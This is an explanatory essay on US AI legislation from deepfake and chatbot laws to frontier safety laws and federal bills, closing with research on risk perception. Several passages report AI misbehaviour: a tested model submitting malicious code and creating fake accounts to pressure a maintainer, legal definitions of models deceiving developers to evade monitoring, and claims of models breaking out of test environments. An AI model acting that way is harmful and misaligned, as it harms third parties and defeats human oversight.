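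The counts also don't measure effort. SB 53 followed a veto, an expert report and a long negotiation with companies, while a deepfake law may only add a phrase about AI to an existing offence. Legislators could have spent more hours on two frontier laws than on a dozen of the simpler deepfake laws, but the trackers don't record hearings or staff time.

### A federal archive with different priorities

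A large study of mostly federal documents gives a very different impression of what American governments worry about. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group, worked with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) to classify about 1,000 documents by the risks they cover. The documents come from AGORA, CSET's archive of AI laws and policies. Most are American, and many are proposals that never took effect.

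In a pilot for *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2025), Mylius, Slattery and colleagues tested five language models against six human reviewers on six documents. CSET reports that they then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, to classify more than 950 documents. The model scored each document from 1 to 3 on each of 24 kinds of risk. A 1 means the document does not mention the risk, and a 2 means it mentions the risk briefly without specific measures. A 3, which the researchers call "good coverage", requires clearly described measures, usually at least a paragraph long.

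Security weaknesses in AI systems, governance failure and lack of robustness were the risks that the most documents covered. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) used the same scores for the 684 federal documents dated between January 2020 and January 20, 2026. The table gives some of their results.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with good coverage |
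|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Governance failure | 267 | 107 |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 71 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 62 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 38 | 10 |
| Exposure to toxic content | 38 | 17 |

Deepfakes are prominent in state laws, but the classification has no separate heading for them, so a sexual deepfake would have to go under something like targeted manipulation or toxic content. Only 16% of the federal documents mention cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, so catastrophe isn't the leading topic there either. Nearly half mention the security of AI systems, but that category is about attacks on AI, such as tampering with a model, and includes many ordinary failures.

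Much of the contrast with the states comes from the federal government's responsibilities. It runs the armed forces and buys AI for its own agencies, so it needs secure, reliable systems. Hung and colleagues found that 415 of the 684 documents mention national security. States write most of the criminal law that applies to people who make sexual deepfakes.

Part of the contrast comes from the counting method. One federal document can count towards many risks, even if it gives each only a sentence, whereas MultiState's deepfake figure counts laws that address deepfakes directly. Only 22% of the documents that mention security have good coverage of it. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also found that its method tends to overstate coverage when documents use the language of governance, and by spring 2026 its researchers had not finished systematically checking the results.

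The most important difference is that the federal study counts proposals, executive orders and agency guidance together with enacted laws. Hung and colleagues say their results measure attention in documents. According to MultiState, Congress had enacted only one major law specifically about AI by August 2025, and it dealt with sexual deepfakes.

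## Why did laws on deepfakes, election content and chatbots pass so quickly?

Congress passed its one major AI law, the Take It Down Act, in 2025, six years after Virginia became the first state to act on sexual deepfakes. In between, a school scandal in New Jersey and fake nude images of the singer Taylor Swift drew wide attention to the problem. Election deepfakes and companion chatbots have their own well-known cases. The dates of the chatbot laws fit well with the idea that such cases led to legislation, but the dates of the deepfake laws fit it rather poorly.

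| Harm | First state laws | Best-known cases | When most states acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | Virginia and California, 2019 | New Jersey school, October 2023; Taylor Swift, January 2024 | 2024 and 2025 |
| Election deepfakes | Texas and California, 2019 | False Biden call, January 2024 | 2024 |
| Companion chatbots | New York and California, 2025 | Lawsuits over the deaths of Sewell Setzer (October 2024) and Adam Raine (August 2025) | 2026 |

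### Sexual deepfakes

In 2019 Virginia's legislature added deepfakes to its law on "revenge porn", the sharing of intimate images without the subject's consent. According to MultiState, California followed later that year, and Hawaii and Georgia in 2021. In 2023 Texas, New York and Minnesota passed laws on deepfakes of adults, and Louisiana and Texas passed laws on deepfakes of children. At least eight states had acted before most Americans had heard of the problem.

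In October 2023, girls at Westfield High School in New Jersey learned that male classmates had used AI to make nude images of them. One of the girls, 14-year-old Francesca Mani, began campaigning for new laws with her mother. Three months later, sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift spread on X, where one post drew tens of millions of views.

Nearly 20 more states passed laws between December 2023 and June 2024. MultiState attributed this partly to "disturbing stories from local high schools and celebrities". But the Swift images probably prompted few of the bills. By February 7, 2024, about two weeks after the images appeared, nearly half of the new AI bills on BSA's list already concerned deepfakes. Legislators can introduce a bill within days, but they are unlikely to have written most of these in that time. The images may have helped pass bills that were already pending.

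Deepfakes were also becoming more common regardless of news coverage. Mei (2026), in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, cites estimates that people had posted over 180,000 deepfake videos online by 2021 and about 720,000 by the summer of 2022. Making one once took thousands of images of the victim, but newer apps needed only a single photograph. Legislators would have heard from more victims in 2024 even if none of them had been famous.

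New Jersey did not pass a deepfake law until April 2025, about 17 months after the Westfield case, when most other states already had one. If a vivid local case were the main reason states passed these laws, New Jersey should have been among the first. The law's breadth may partly explain the delay, since it covers deceptive deepfakes made for a range of unlawful purposes and carries penalties of up to five years in prison.

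Most states had an easier job because they only had to extend an existing ban. Their revenge porn statutes already prohibited sharing real intimate images without consent, and legislators amended them to cover AI-generated images.

Laws on AI-generated sexual images of children use wording that is older than modern AI. Ballotpedia traces it to a 1996 federal law against computer-generated images that appeared to show a minor in a sexual act. The Supreme Court found parts of that law too broad in 2002, and Congress replaced them the next year with a narrower rule on images "indistinguishable from" those of a real minor. States have used similar language since the 1990s. A legislator drafting a bill in 2024 could start from text that courts had already tested.

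Free speech has so far been a smaller obstacle to laws on sexual deepfakes than to laws on election content. Mei argues that the Constitution still largely protects AI-generated sexual images, because none of the recognised exceptions, such as obscenity, fits them well. But the supreme courts of Illinois and Minnesota upheld revenge porn laws in 2019 and 2020, in cases involving real images.

The federal law also had named victims. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024 with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Cruz campaigned for it alongside Elliston Berry, a Texas girl who was 14 when a classmate made fake nude pictures of her. The House passed it by 409 to 2, and President Trump signed it on May 19, 2025. The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether real or AI-generated. Engine's *As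 the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) notes that since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours. The 48 hours start when the person shown makes a valid request.

A bill more closely linked to Swift made slower progress, even though she was the more famous victim. Within a week of the images appearing, senators introduced the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people responsible. The Senate passed it in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended.

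### Election deepfakes

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received automated calls that imitated President Biden's voice and urged Democrats to save their votes for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had commissioned the recording and later said he wanted to draw attention to the danger. Within three weeks, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that an existing law limiting automated calls covered AI-generated voices. It later fined Kramer $6 million.

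Fourteen states still enacted rules on deepfakes in political communications between January 1 and July 31, 2024, according to the Brennan Center (2024), a law and policy institute. But Texas and California had passed election deepfake laws in 2019, and Minnesota, Washington and Michigan had done so in 2023, before the faked call. A presidential election was also due in November 2024. The election, the call and the arrival of cheap voice-cloning tools all encouraged legislation within the same few months, so we cannot tell from the dates how much the call contributed.

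The Brennan Center also found "remarkably little new policy" on other ways AI might affect elections, such as attacks on election security or the use of AI by election offices. This contrast is better evidence for the visibility explanation than the timing is, because the same legislators, facing the same election, acted on fake candidates that voters could see and hear but mostly left the less visible risks alone. However, they may have thought existing security rules already dealt with those risks.

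Most election deepfake laws allow deepfakes that are labelled as manipulated. Ballotpedia counted 28 states with election deepfake laws in July 2025, and 18 of them applied the laws only within a set number of days of an election. Three states banned deepfakes before an election without a general exception for labelled material.

In California, one of the three, Governor Newsom signed the law on September 17, 2024. Christopher Kohls, who had used AI to imitate Kamala Harris's voice in a parody campaign advertisement, sued, and a federal judge, John Mendez, blocked most of the law on October 2. Mendez accepted that deepfakes could harm elections but thought the law was far too broad, because it would also suppress satire and criticism that voters could answer with their own speech. In August 2025 he struck it down for violating the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech.

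That month Mendez also struck down a second California law, which required large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes. He based that ruling on a federal statute that shields websites from liability for what their users post, rather than on free speech. In January 2025 another federal judge refused to block a similar law in Minnesota, without deciding whether it was constitutional.

The California rulings may partly explain why the number of states with election deepfake laws stopped growing after July 2025, even with congressional elections approaching. They also show a drawback of passing laws quickly, since a legislature can react to a scandal within months and then lose the law in court before the next election.

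### Companion chatbots

Chatbot laws best fit the explanation that a triggering event leads to legislation. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after forming an intense attachment to a character on the chatbot service Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Such suits usually treat a chatbot as a defective product. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* lists the main claims as unsafe design, failure to warn of known risks, negligence and deceptive marketing.

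In May 2025 a federal judge let Garcia's case proceed, declining to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage. Tech Oversight Project's *AI Preemption Takes Center Stage, AI Chatbots Under Fire* overstated the ruling by presenting it as a rejection of free speech rights for chatbots.

New York passed the first companion chatbot law that same month, as part of its state budget. It requires operators to remind users that they are not talking to a human and to respond when a user expresses thoughts of self-harm. The Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law* describes California's Senate Bill 243 (SB 243) as the first, but Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) points out that New York's law came earlier in the year.

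Padilla, a San Diego Democrat, introduced SB 243 in January 2025, three months after Garcia sued. Garcia appeared with him at a press conference and testified at several hearings. The Senate had approved the bill 28 to 5 before a hearing on July 15, according to the California Assembly Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025).

The case people now most associate with chatbot laws came later. In late August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him. Padilla then wrote to every member of the legislature about the case. The Assembly passed SB 243 by 59 to 1 on September 10, the Senate approved the final version by 33 to 3 the next day, and Newsom signed it on October 13.

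The Raine case therefore cannot explain why the bill existed or why it passed the Senate the first time. The case may have won over a few doubters, but the bill had also changed. The July version included audits, which the senator's summary of the signed law does not mention. Some legislators may have found the final text easier to accept.

SB 243 requires operators to:

- tell users that a companion chatbot is AI, and regularly remind those they know to be minors;
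- take steps to keep sexual content from minors;
- follow a protocol when users express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service;
- report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, starting in July 2027.

People whom a violation injures can sue. That is a stronger form of enforcement than any of the three frontier safety laws provides.

### From a ballot measure to Adam's Law

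On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have required companies to show that companion chatbots met basic safety requirements before offering them to minors. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) attributed the veto to a multimillion-dollar lobbying campaign. Newsom said the bill might lead to a total ban on minors using these products. The Raine case was by then seven weeks old and had drawn national coverage, so a sympathetic case could help a moderate bill pass but still not be enough to get a stricter one signed.

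Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that had sponsored AB 1064, then tried to take a proposed law directly to voters, which California allows if supporters collect enough signatures. OpenAI prepared a rival measure, which, according to CalMatters (2026), largely repeated existing law, while the Common Sense version would have restricted which AI systems children could use. The two merged their proposals in January 2026. Common Sense Media (2026) said the joint measure would require technology that estimates users' ages, ban advertising aimed at children, and stop chatbots from encouraging emotional dependence.

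Other children's groups objected to a company helping to write its own rules. On February 12, Fairplay (2026) and another advocacy group, Encode AI, welcomed OpenAI's decision not to go through with the measure. A month later EPIC (2026), a privacy group, was still pressing the company to withdraw it fully, arguing that its protections were too narrow and that it would limit families' ability to sue. Engine, which lobbies for startups, still expected in June that a children's AI measure would reach the November ballot. By then Common Sense Media had endorsed a new bill by Padilla and two Assembly members, and the effort had moved back to the legislature.

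That bill became Adam's Law, named after Raine. The Senate passed it 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, and Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026. A photograph in the Associated Press's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026) shows Maria Raine at an event that day, sitting between two legislators and holding a picture of her son.

The new law goes well beyond SB 243. *A Victory for Children*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, lists default settings for children that only a parent can change, including time limits and no notifications. Companies must alert a parent to a credible threat of imminent self-harm, and they are liable if they fail to take reasonable steps against outputs such as romantic roleplay or excessive flattery. The law also adds risk assessments and independent audits.

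OpenAI supported the bill after months of talks. In *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, Forlini (2026) reports that Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic also took part, and that Anthropic negotiated an exemption from the law's duties because it does not allow users under 18. Unlike the AB 1064 campaign, this one ended with the largest chatbot company supporting a demanding bill named after a victim.

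New York followed on October 28, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second chatbot law. It bans twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature for users under 18, such as claiming to be a real person with feelings or encouraging secrecy. Only the state attorney general can bring a case, but according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), penalties can include shutting a chatbot down.

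### Where the parties differ

The companion chatbot laws that Republican-run states passed in 2026 impose much the same basic duties as those in Democratic-run states. The Future of Privacy Forum's tracker shows that Republican-run Georgia and Democratic-run Connecticut and Washington require a reminder every three hours, and every hour for minors, that the chatbot is not human.

The main disagreement is over who should control a child's access. Brennen found that bills with Republican support were more likely to include strong age verification and parental oversight. Age verification means checking a user's age, for instance against an identity document, instead of accepting the user's word. Critics of age verification object that it requires adults as well as children to hand over personal data. Parental oversight creates a problem for teenagers who want to ask about something they would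 not discuss at home.

By autumn the division was less clear. Adam's Law gives parents control over a child's settings and uses an age signal that an earlier California law required. New York's new law also requires age checks, but LaCasse notes in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies must offer a method that does not depend on government identification and must delete the age data afterwards. Both states have accepted age checks in principle and are trying to limit the harm to privacy.

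Congress is having the same argument but has not yet enacted a law. The CHATBOT Act, from Cruz and the Hawaii Democrat Brian Schatz, would make companies build "family accounts" that let parents manage a child's use. Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026) called it an early test of whether Congress could write rules that survive a free speech challenge. By late August 2026, it and a children's privacy bill from Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, had each passed a Senate committee, and the House had passed a chatbot bill, the KIDS Act.

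The difficulty is getting the two chambers to agree. The House passed its child safety package by a wide margin in late June, but several senators called it "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. In late October, ABC News still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI.

### Victims, templates and copied bills

Most of this history includes a named victim, and people tend to do more for one known person than for many unknown ones, which psychologists call the identifiable victim effect. The effect fits the cases of Setzer and Raine well but fits election deepfakes poorly, since the best-known target was a sitting president and the people misled were anonymous voters. It also cannot explain the first sexual deepfake laws, which at least eight states passed before the cases that made the issue famous.

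Having an existing statute to amend is a good explanation for why sexual deepfake laws passed quickly, but not for why chatbot laws did. California's SB 243, for example, added a new chapter to the state's business code (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025). But legislators working on chatbots could borrow from years of proposals to protect children on social media. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) complains that many chatbot bills copy age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans from those proposals, even though these measures worked badly there. Whether or not that criticism is fair, borrowing provisions saves time. New York's second chatbot law, for example, builds on the state's earlier act against addictive social media feeds.

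Legislators also borrowed from each other. In March 2026 Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* identified bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska with the same structure as a new Oregon law. All but Georgia's excluded chatbots built into another service, which could exempt Google and Meta, and they narrowed the grounds on which victims could sue. Google publicly supported three of the six. A trade group whose members include Google said it had seen no model bill, but that Google had been consistent about what it wanted. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) later reported that technology companies were trying to write state rules that exempted some of their main products. Advocates circulate text too, such as EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill*, a model for legislators who want stricter rules.

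Four of the six bills became law in some form. Arizona's governor vetoed that state's bill, and Nebraska's stalled, but Nebraska passed chatbot rules through a different bill the same year. These six did far better than most companion chatbot bills, fewer than one in seven of which passed in the first half of 2026, by Brennen's count. The sample is small, and reporters were more likely to notice bills that were already moving. Still, a ready-made text that the largest companies could accept would speed up a bill on any subject. New York and Illinois also borrowed heavily from California's frontier safety law. Copying can therefore help explain how fast a law spreads once one state has passed it, but it does not explain why so many more states copied the chatbot laws.

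## Have measures on catastrophic AI risk stalled?

California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic AI risk, in August 2024, nine months before any state had a law on companion chatbots. Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later. According to CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), he thought it was too broadly written and not properly based on risk. Critics also objected to the fixed computing threshold that decided which models the bill covered. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), they worried that the threshold would soon be out of date, so that the law would cover routine models and miss smaller ones with dangerous abilities.

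Three states have enacted frontier safety laws since the veto:

- California enacted SB 53 in September 2025.
- New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the state replaced its text with an amended version in 2026.
- Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. It is the first of the three to require yearly outside audits, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, point out.

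Connecticut enacted only whistleblower protections, as Brennen notes.

Similar bills elsewhere have not become law. CSIS names bills in Michigan and Massachusetts that also rely on published safety frameworks. Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah ended their 2026 sessions without passing their bills on catastrophic risk and child safety. In late October, the American Enterprise Institute still listed only California, New York and Illinois as having such laws.

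Illinois legislators estimate that these three states make up about 40% of the US AI market, according to Dougherty (2026), a reporter for Capitol News Illinois. But only California's law is in force. The other two laws take effect in January 2027, and the Illinois audits start in January 2028.

### What a frontier safety law requires

The three laws require developers to take much the same steps. The details below come from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* as passed by its first chamber.

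1. The developer checks whether the law applies. The threshold of 10^26 computing operations includes any used to train the model further after the original run. A developer whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year counts as "large" and has extra duties.
2. A large developer publishes a safety framework and follows it. The framework explains how the company decides which abilities would make a model dangerous, what it does to reduce the risk, and how it stops outsiders from stealing unreleased models. The company reviews the framework every year and explains any major change within 30 days.
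3. On releasing a new model, every frontier developer publishes a report on its intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer adds a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and describes how far outside evaluators were involved.
4. A large developer also sends the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models inside the company. The default is every three months.
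5. If a critical safety incident occurs, the developer reports it to the state.

Most kinds of critical safety incident involve actual harm. They include any harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and death or injury caused by tampering with a model, stealing it or losing control of it. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

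| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
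| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |

Pozza, Scott and White explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that New York's new office can also write further rules. Large developers will pay its running costs.

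None of these laws sets a level of risk above which a company must hold back a model. Each company chooses its own thresholds, and the attorney general can penalise it for failing to follow them. This gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because a precise promise is easier to break. The penalties are also small, since a first fine of $1 million would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that counts as large.

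The Illinois audit addresses part of this weakness. The auditor can read unredacted documents and must judge whether the company has substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure. The company must then publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days. The company and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the findings. But the audit is about compliance, and the bill does not require the auditor to test any model, so a company could pass by faithfully following a weak framework.

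### What California dropped after SB 1047

SB 1047 would have gone considerably further than SB 53. It would have required developers to:

- hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling mass casualties or similarly severe harm;
- keep the ability to shut a model down completely;
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026;
- report safety incidents within 72 hours.

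SB 53 includes none of these, though it kept whistleblower protections. The Carnegie Endowment attributes the change partly to the controversy over SB 1047, after which state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability. But SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 computing operations, which New York and Illinois also use, so the critics' objection to a fixed number applies to these laws too.

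New York weakened its law in a similar way. The original version would have required large developers to put safety protocols in place and audit them as a condition of releasing a model, according to *From Transparency to Oversight*, which the law firm Kilpatrick published before the amendment. The amended text has no audit requirement. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The limit is now $1 million instead of $10 million for a first violation, and $3 million instead of $30 million for each later one.

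Other states have since restored some of what California dropped. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, and Illinois added that deadline and the audits. *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate* (Varona, 2026) reported that the Illinois House passed its bill unanimously. No state has restored the limit on releasing dangerous models.

### Where Congress stands

At the start of December 2026, Congress had not passed a binding law on frontier models. The strongest federal controls came from the executive branch. Brennen reported that by July the Trump administration had restricted or delayed the release of some advanced models on national security grounds. In December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring government approval before a release would formalise what the administration was already doing.

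The administration has also relied on voluntary promises. In September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a joint commitment on independent audits and internal controls. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball took this to mean the country would stick with self-regulation. On December 3 the companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, though the accord remains "nonbinding", according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that control standards and board reviews are due in January.

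US House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune was negotiating a frontier AI bill with Senators Cruz and Klobuchar. Their draft would have required developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and allowed the government to block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state AI laws.

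By December 4, Hashim and colleagues had counted three serious bills on frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Two House Democrats and one House Republican | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat |
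| Who tests the models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Main control | Models must meet government safety standards | Every advanced model needs approval before release | No binding federal safety standards |

The most ambitious measure, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. It would also let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities and require meaningful human oversight. In effect, the centre could ban fully automated AI research. But most of the act's provisions would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim calls a very long wait given how quickly AI is advancing.

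The act is also still a discussion draft. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then will lapse. Sponsors can reintroduce lapsed bills, but nearly all of the committee and floor work is still to come.

### Did the incidents of 2026 lead to bills?

If salience influences legislation, bills on catastrophic risk should become more common once people can picture the danger. Several events in 2026 made that easier.

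In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran an exercise with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. According to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), no harm resulted. The case therefore drew attention to the risk without causing visible harm.

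Even if all three state laws had been in force, they probably would not have required a report of that kind of incident, because nobody was hurt and the deception was aimed at a stranger rather than at Anthropic's controls. Legislators wrote the reporting rules for disasters and a specific kind of warning sign, so states might not learn of other near misses that make the danger easier to see.

Politicians did start to cite such incidents. On September 13, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) wrote that developers were losing control of AI agents. He said he had been hearing about an existential threat from AI "for years". In a letter to the Senate three days after that post, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than a dozen other groups pointed to the summer's "wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and called for binding standards.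 Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3.

The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act made the same argument when they published its outline on November 19. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs complaining of models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Her co-sponsor Don Beyer mentioned recent incidents alongside experts' warnings. The sponsors released the draft text on December 2, about five months after the Mythos test. California's SB 243 appeared three months after the first lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death and took another nine months to become law. So the lack of a federal frontier law by December is weak evidence that legislators ignored the incidents.

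Congress was already working on frontier AI before July. On June 4, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Three weeks later, another House bill proposed requiring developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). The Illinois legislature had passed its law in May. The incidents therefore cannot explain why these measures were introduced, but they may help explain why the later bills were stricter and did not override state laws.

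In the same months, models also became more capable, large AI companies asked for regulation, and Democrats won control of Congress in November. Four of the five sponsors of the December bills are Democrats, who were still in the minority that month and could propose strict rules without having to pass them. The sponsors' statements are evidence that the incidents gave them arguments, but not that the incidents changed their minds.

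AI's discovery of weaknesses in cryptography came too late to have prompted the SAFE AI Act. The National Security Agency called for "immediate" upgrades to encryption in early December, after disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. By then the Act's outline was already two weeks old, and Schiff had been working on AI proposals since at least September.

The administration's limits on model releases count against a simple version of the view that governments act on harms they can see. Officials imposed the limits on national security grounds before the July incident, without waiting for a victim or a new statute. These controls don't appear in a count of laws. They may have made a statute seem less urgent, since the government was already restricting the models that most worried officials.

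One Senate decision fits the visibility explanation better. The Senate Commerce Committee had scheduled a session on AI legislation before the August recess, but its chair, Cruz, cancelled it and said he wanted to concentrate on child safety, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Cruz put a visible harm ahead of a catastrophic one, though his choice may also have been practical, because the House had already passed its child safety package and the frontier bill was still under negotiation.

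Most state legislatures had finished their 2026 sessions by July, so they have had little chance to respond to the year's events. The first good test of how those events affected state legislators will come in early 2027.

State measures on catastrophic AI risk have not stalled. The states went from no frontier safety laws to three in ten months, while sexual deepfake laws reached only four states in their first three years. Frontier safety laws have spread more slowly than the companion chatbot laws of 2026, but "narrower" describes them most accurately. They apply mainly to a few large companies and mostly require them to publish, report and follow their own plans. The bills in Congress would do much more, but none has passed.

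## Why do people neglect some unlikely disasters and overreact to others?

Whether the incidents of 2026 lead state legislators to act on catastrophic AI risk depends partly on how people judge dangers that are unlikely or have never occurred. People overreact to some of these dangers and ignore others. The availability heuristic and probability neglect explain part of the difference, but they predict opposite reactions to a frightening disaster without precedent. Some of the best-known experiments in this field have also failed to replicate.

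### Judging by what comes to mind

In *Availability* (1973), Tversky and Kahneman reported ten studies of how people estimate frequency. In one, they played students a recorded list of 39 names, with 19 very famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. The famous names were women's on some lists and men's on others. Afterwards, 99 of the students judged whether they had heard more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. A separate group tried to write down the names and recalled an average of 12.3 of the 19 famous ones and 8.4 of the 20 others.

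The students seem to have judged each group's size by how readily its members came to mind. This usually works, because common things are easier to remember than rare ones, but it fails when something other than frequency makes an example memorable. The famous names came to mind more easily and in greater numbers, so the experiment leaves open which of the two the students relied on.

People make similar mistakes about causes of death. *Availability*, an essay on Read the Sequences about the same heuristic, summarises a 1978 study by Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues. Participants thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, when disease killed about sixteen times as many. They also thought homicide was more common than suicide, though suicide caused twice as many deaths.

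People have no past AI catastrophes to recall. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people judge how likely an event without precedent is by trying to construct a story that leads to it. They think the event likely if one compelling story comes to mind, and nearly impossible if no reasonable story does. This was speculation, which Tversky and Kahneman did not test. Their best supporting evidence was a 1962 study in which people who managed land on flood plains seemed to treat the worst recent flood as the largest loss worth worrying about.

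### When the odds stop mattering

Sunstein's clearest evidence for probability neglect came from an experiment in Rottenstreich and Hsee's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001). The researchers asked people to imagine a study that carried some chance of a painful but harmless electric shock, and to name the most they would pay to avoid taking part. Other people answered the same question about a $20 penalty. Sunstein gives the median answers:

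| Bad outcome | Price to avoid a 1% chance | Price to avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

People would pay 18 times as much to avoid a 99% chance of losing $20 as to avoid a 1% chance, but only 43% more to avoid a 99% chance of the shock than a 1% chance. At 1%, they would pay seven times as much to avoid the shock as to avoid the $20 penalty. They did not simply consider the shock worse, because at 99% they would pay less to avoid it than to avoid the penalty. In deciding how much to pay to avoid the shock, they seem to have responded mostly to the thought of pain, whatever the odds.

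The payments were imaginary, and each person saw only one probability. Someone pricing a 1% shock and a 99% shock side by side might have set the prices further apart. Sunstein tried to confirm the pattern by asking 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from drinking water. With a plain description of the cancer, a tenfold increase in the risk raised the average payment by 173%, from about $71 to $194. With a gruesome description, the same increase in risk raised it by 81%, from about $133 to $241. The percentage increase was smaller with the gruesome description, as he expected, but the difference was not statistically significant.

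A larger test, *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), went against the theory. It repeated a different experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee, who had found that an emotionally appealing prize became more popular relative to a plain one when winning was unlikely. The FLoRA Replication Atlas, a database of repeated studies, records a very small effect in the opposite direction (less than a tenth of a standard deviation). This weakens the general claim that strong feelings make people less sensitive to probability, but it does not refute the finding about shocks, since *Many Labs 2* tested choices between prizes.

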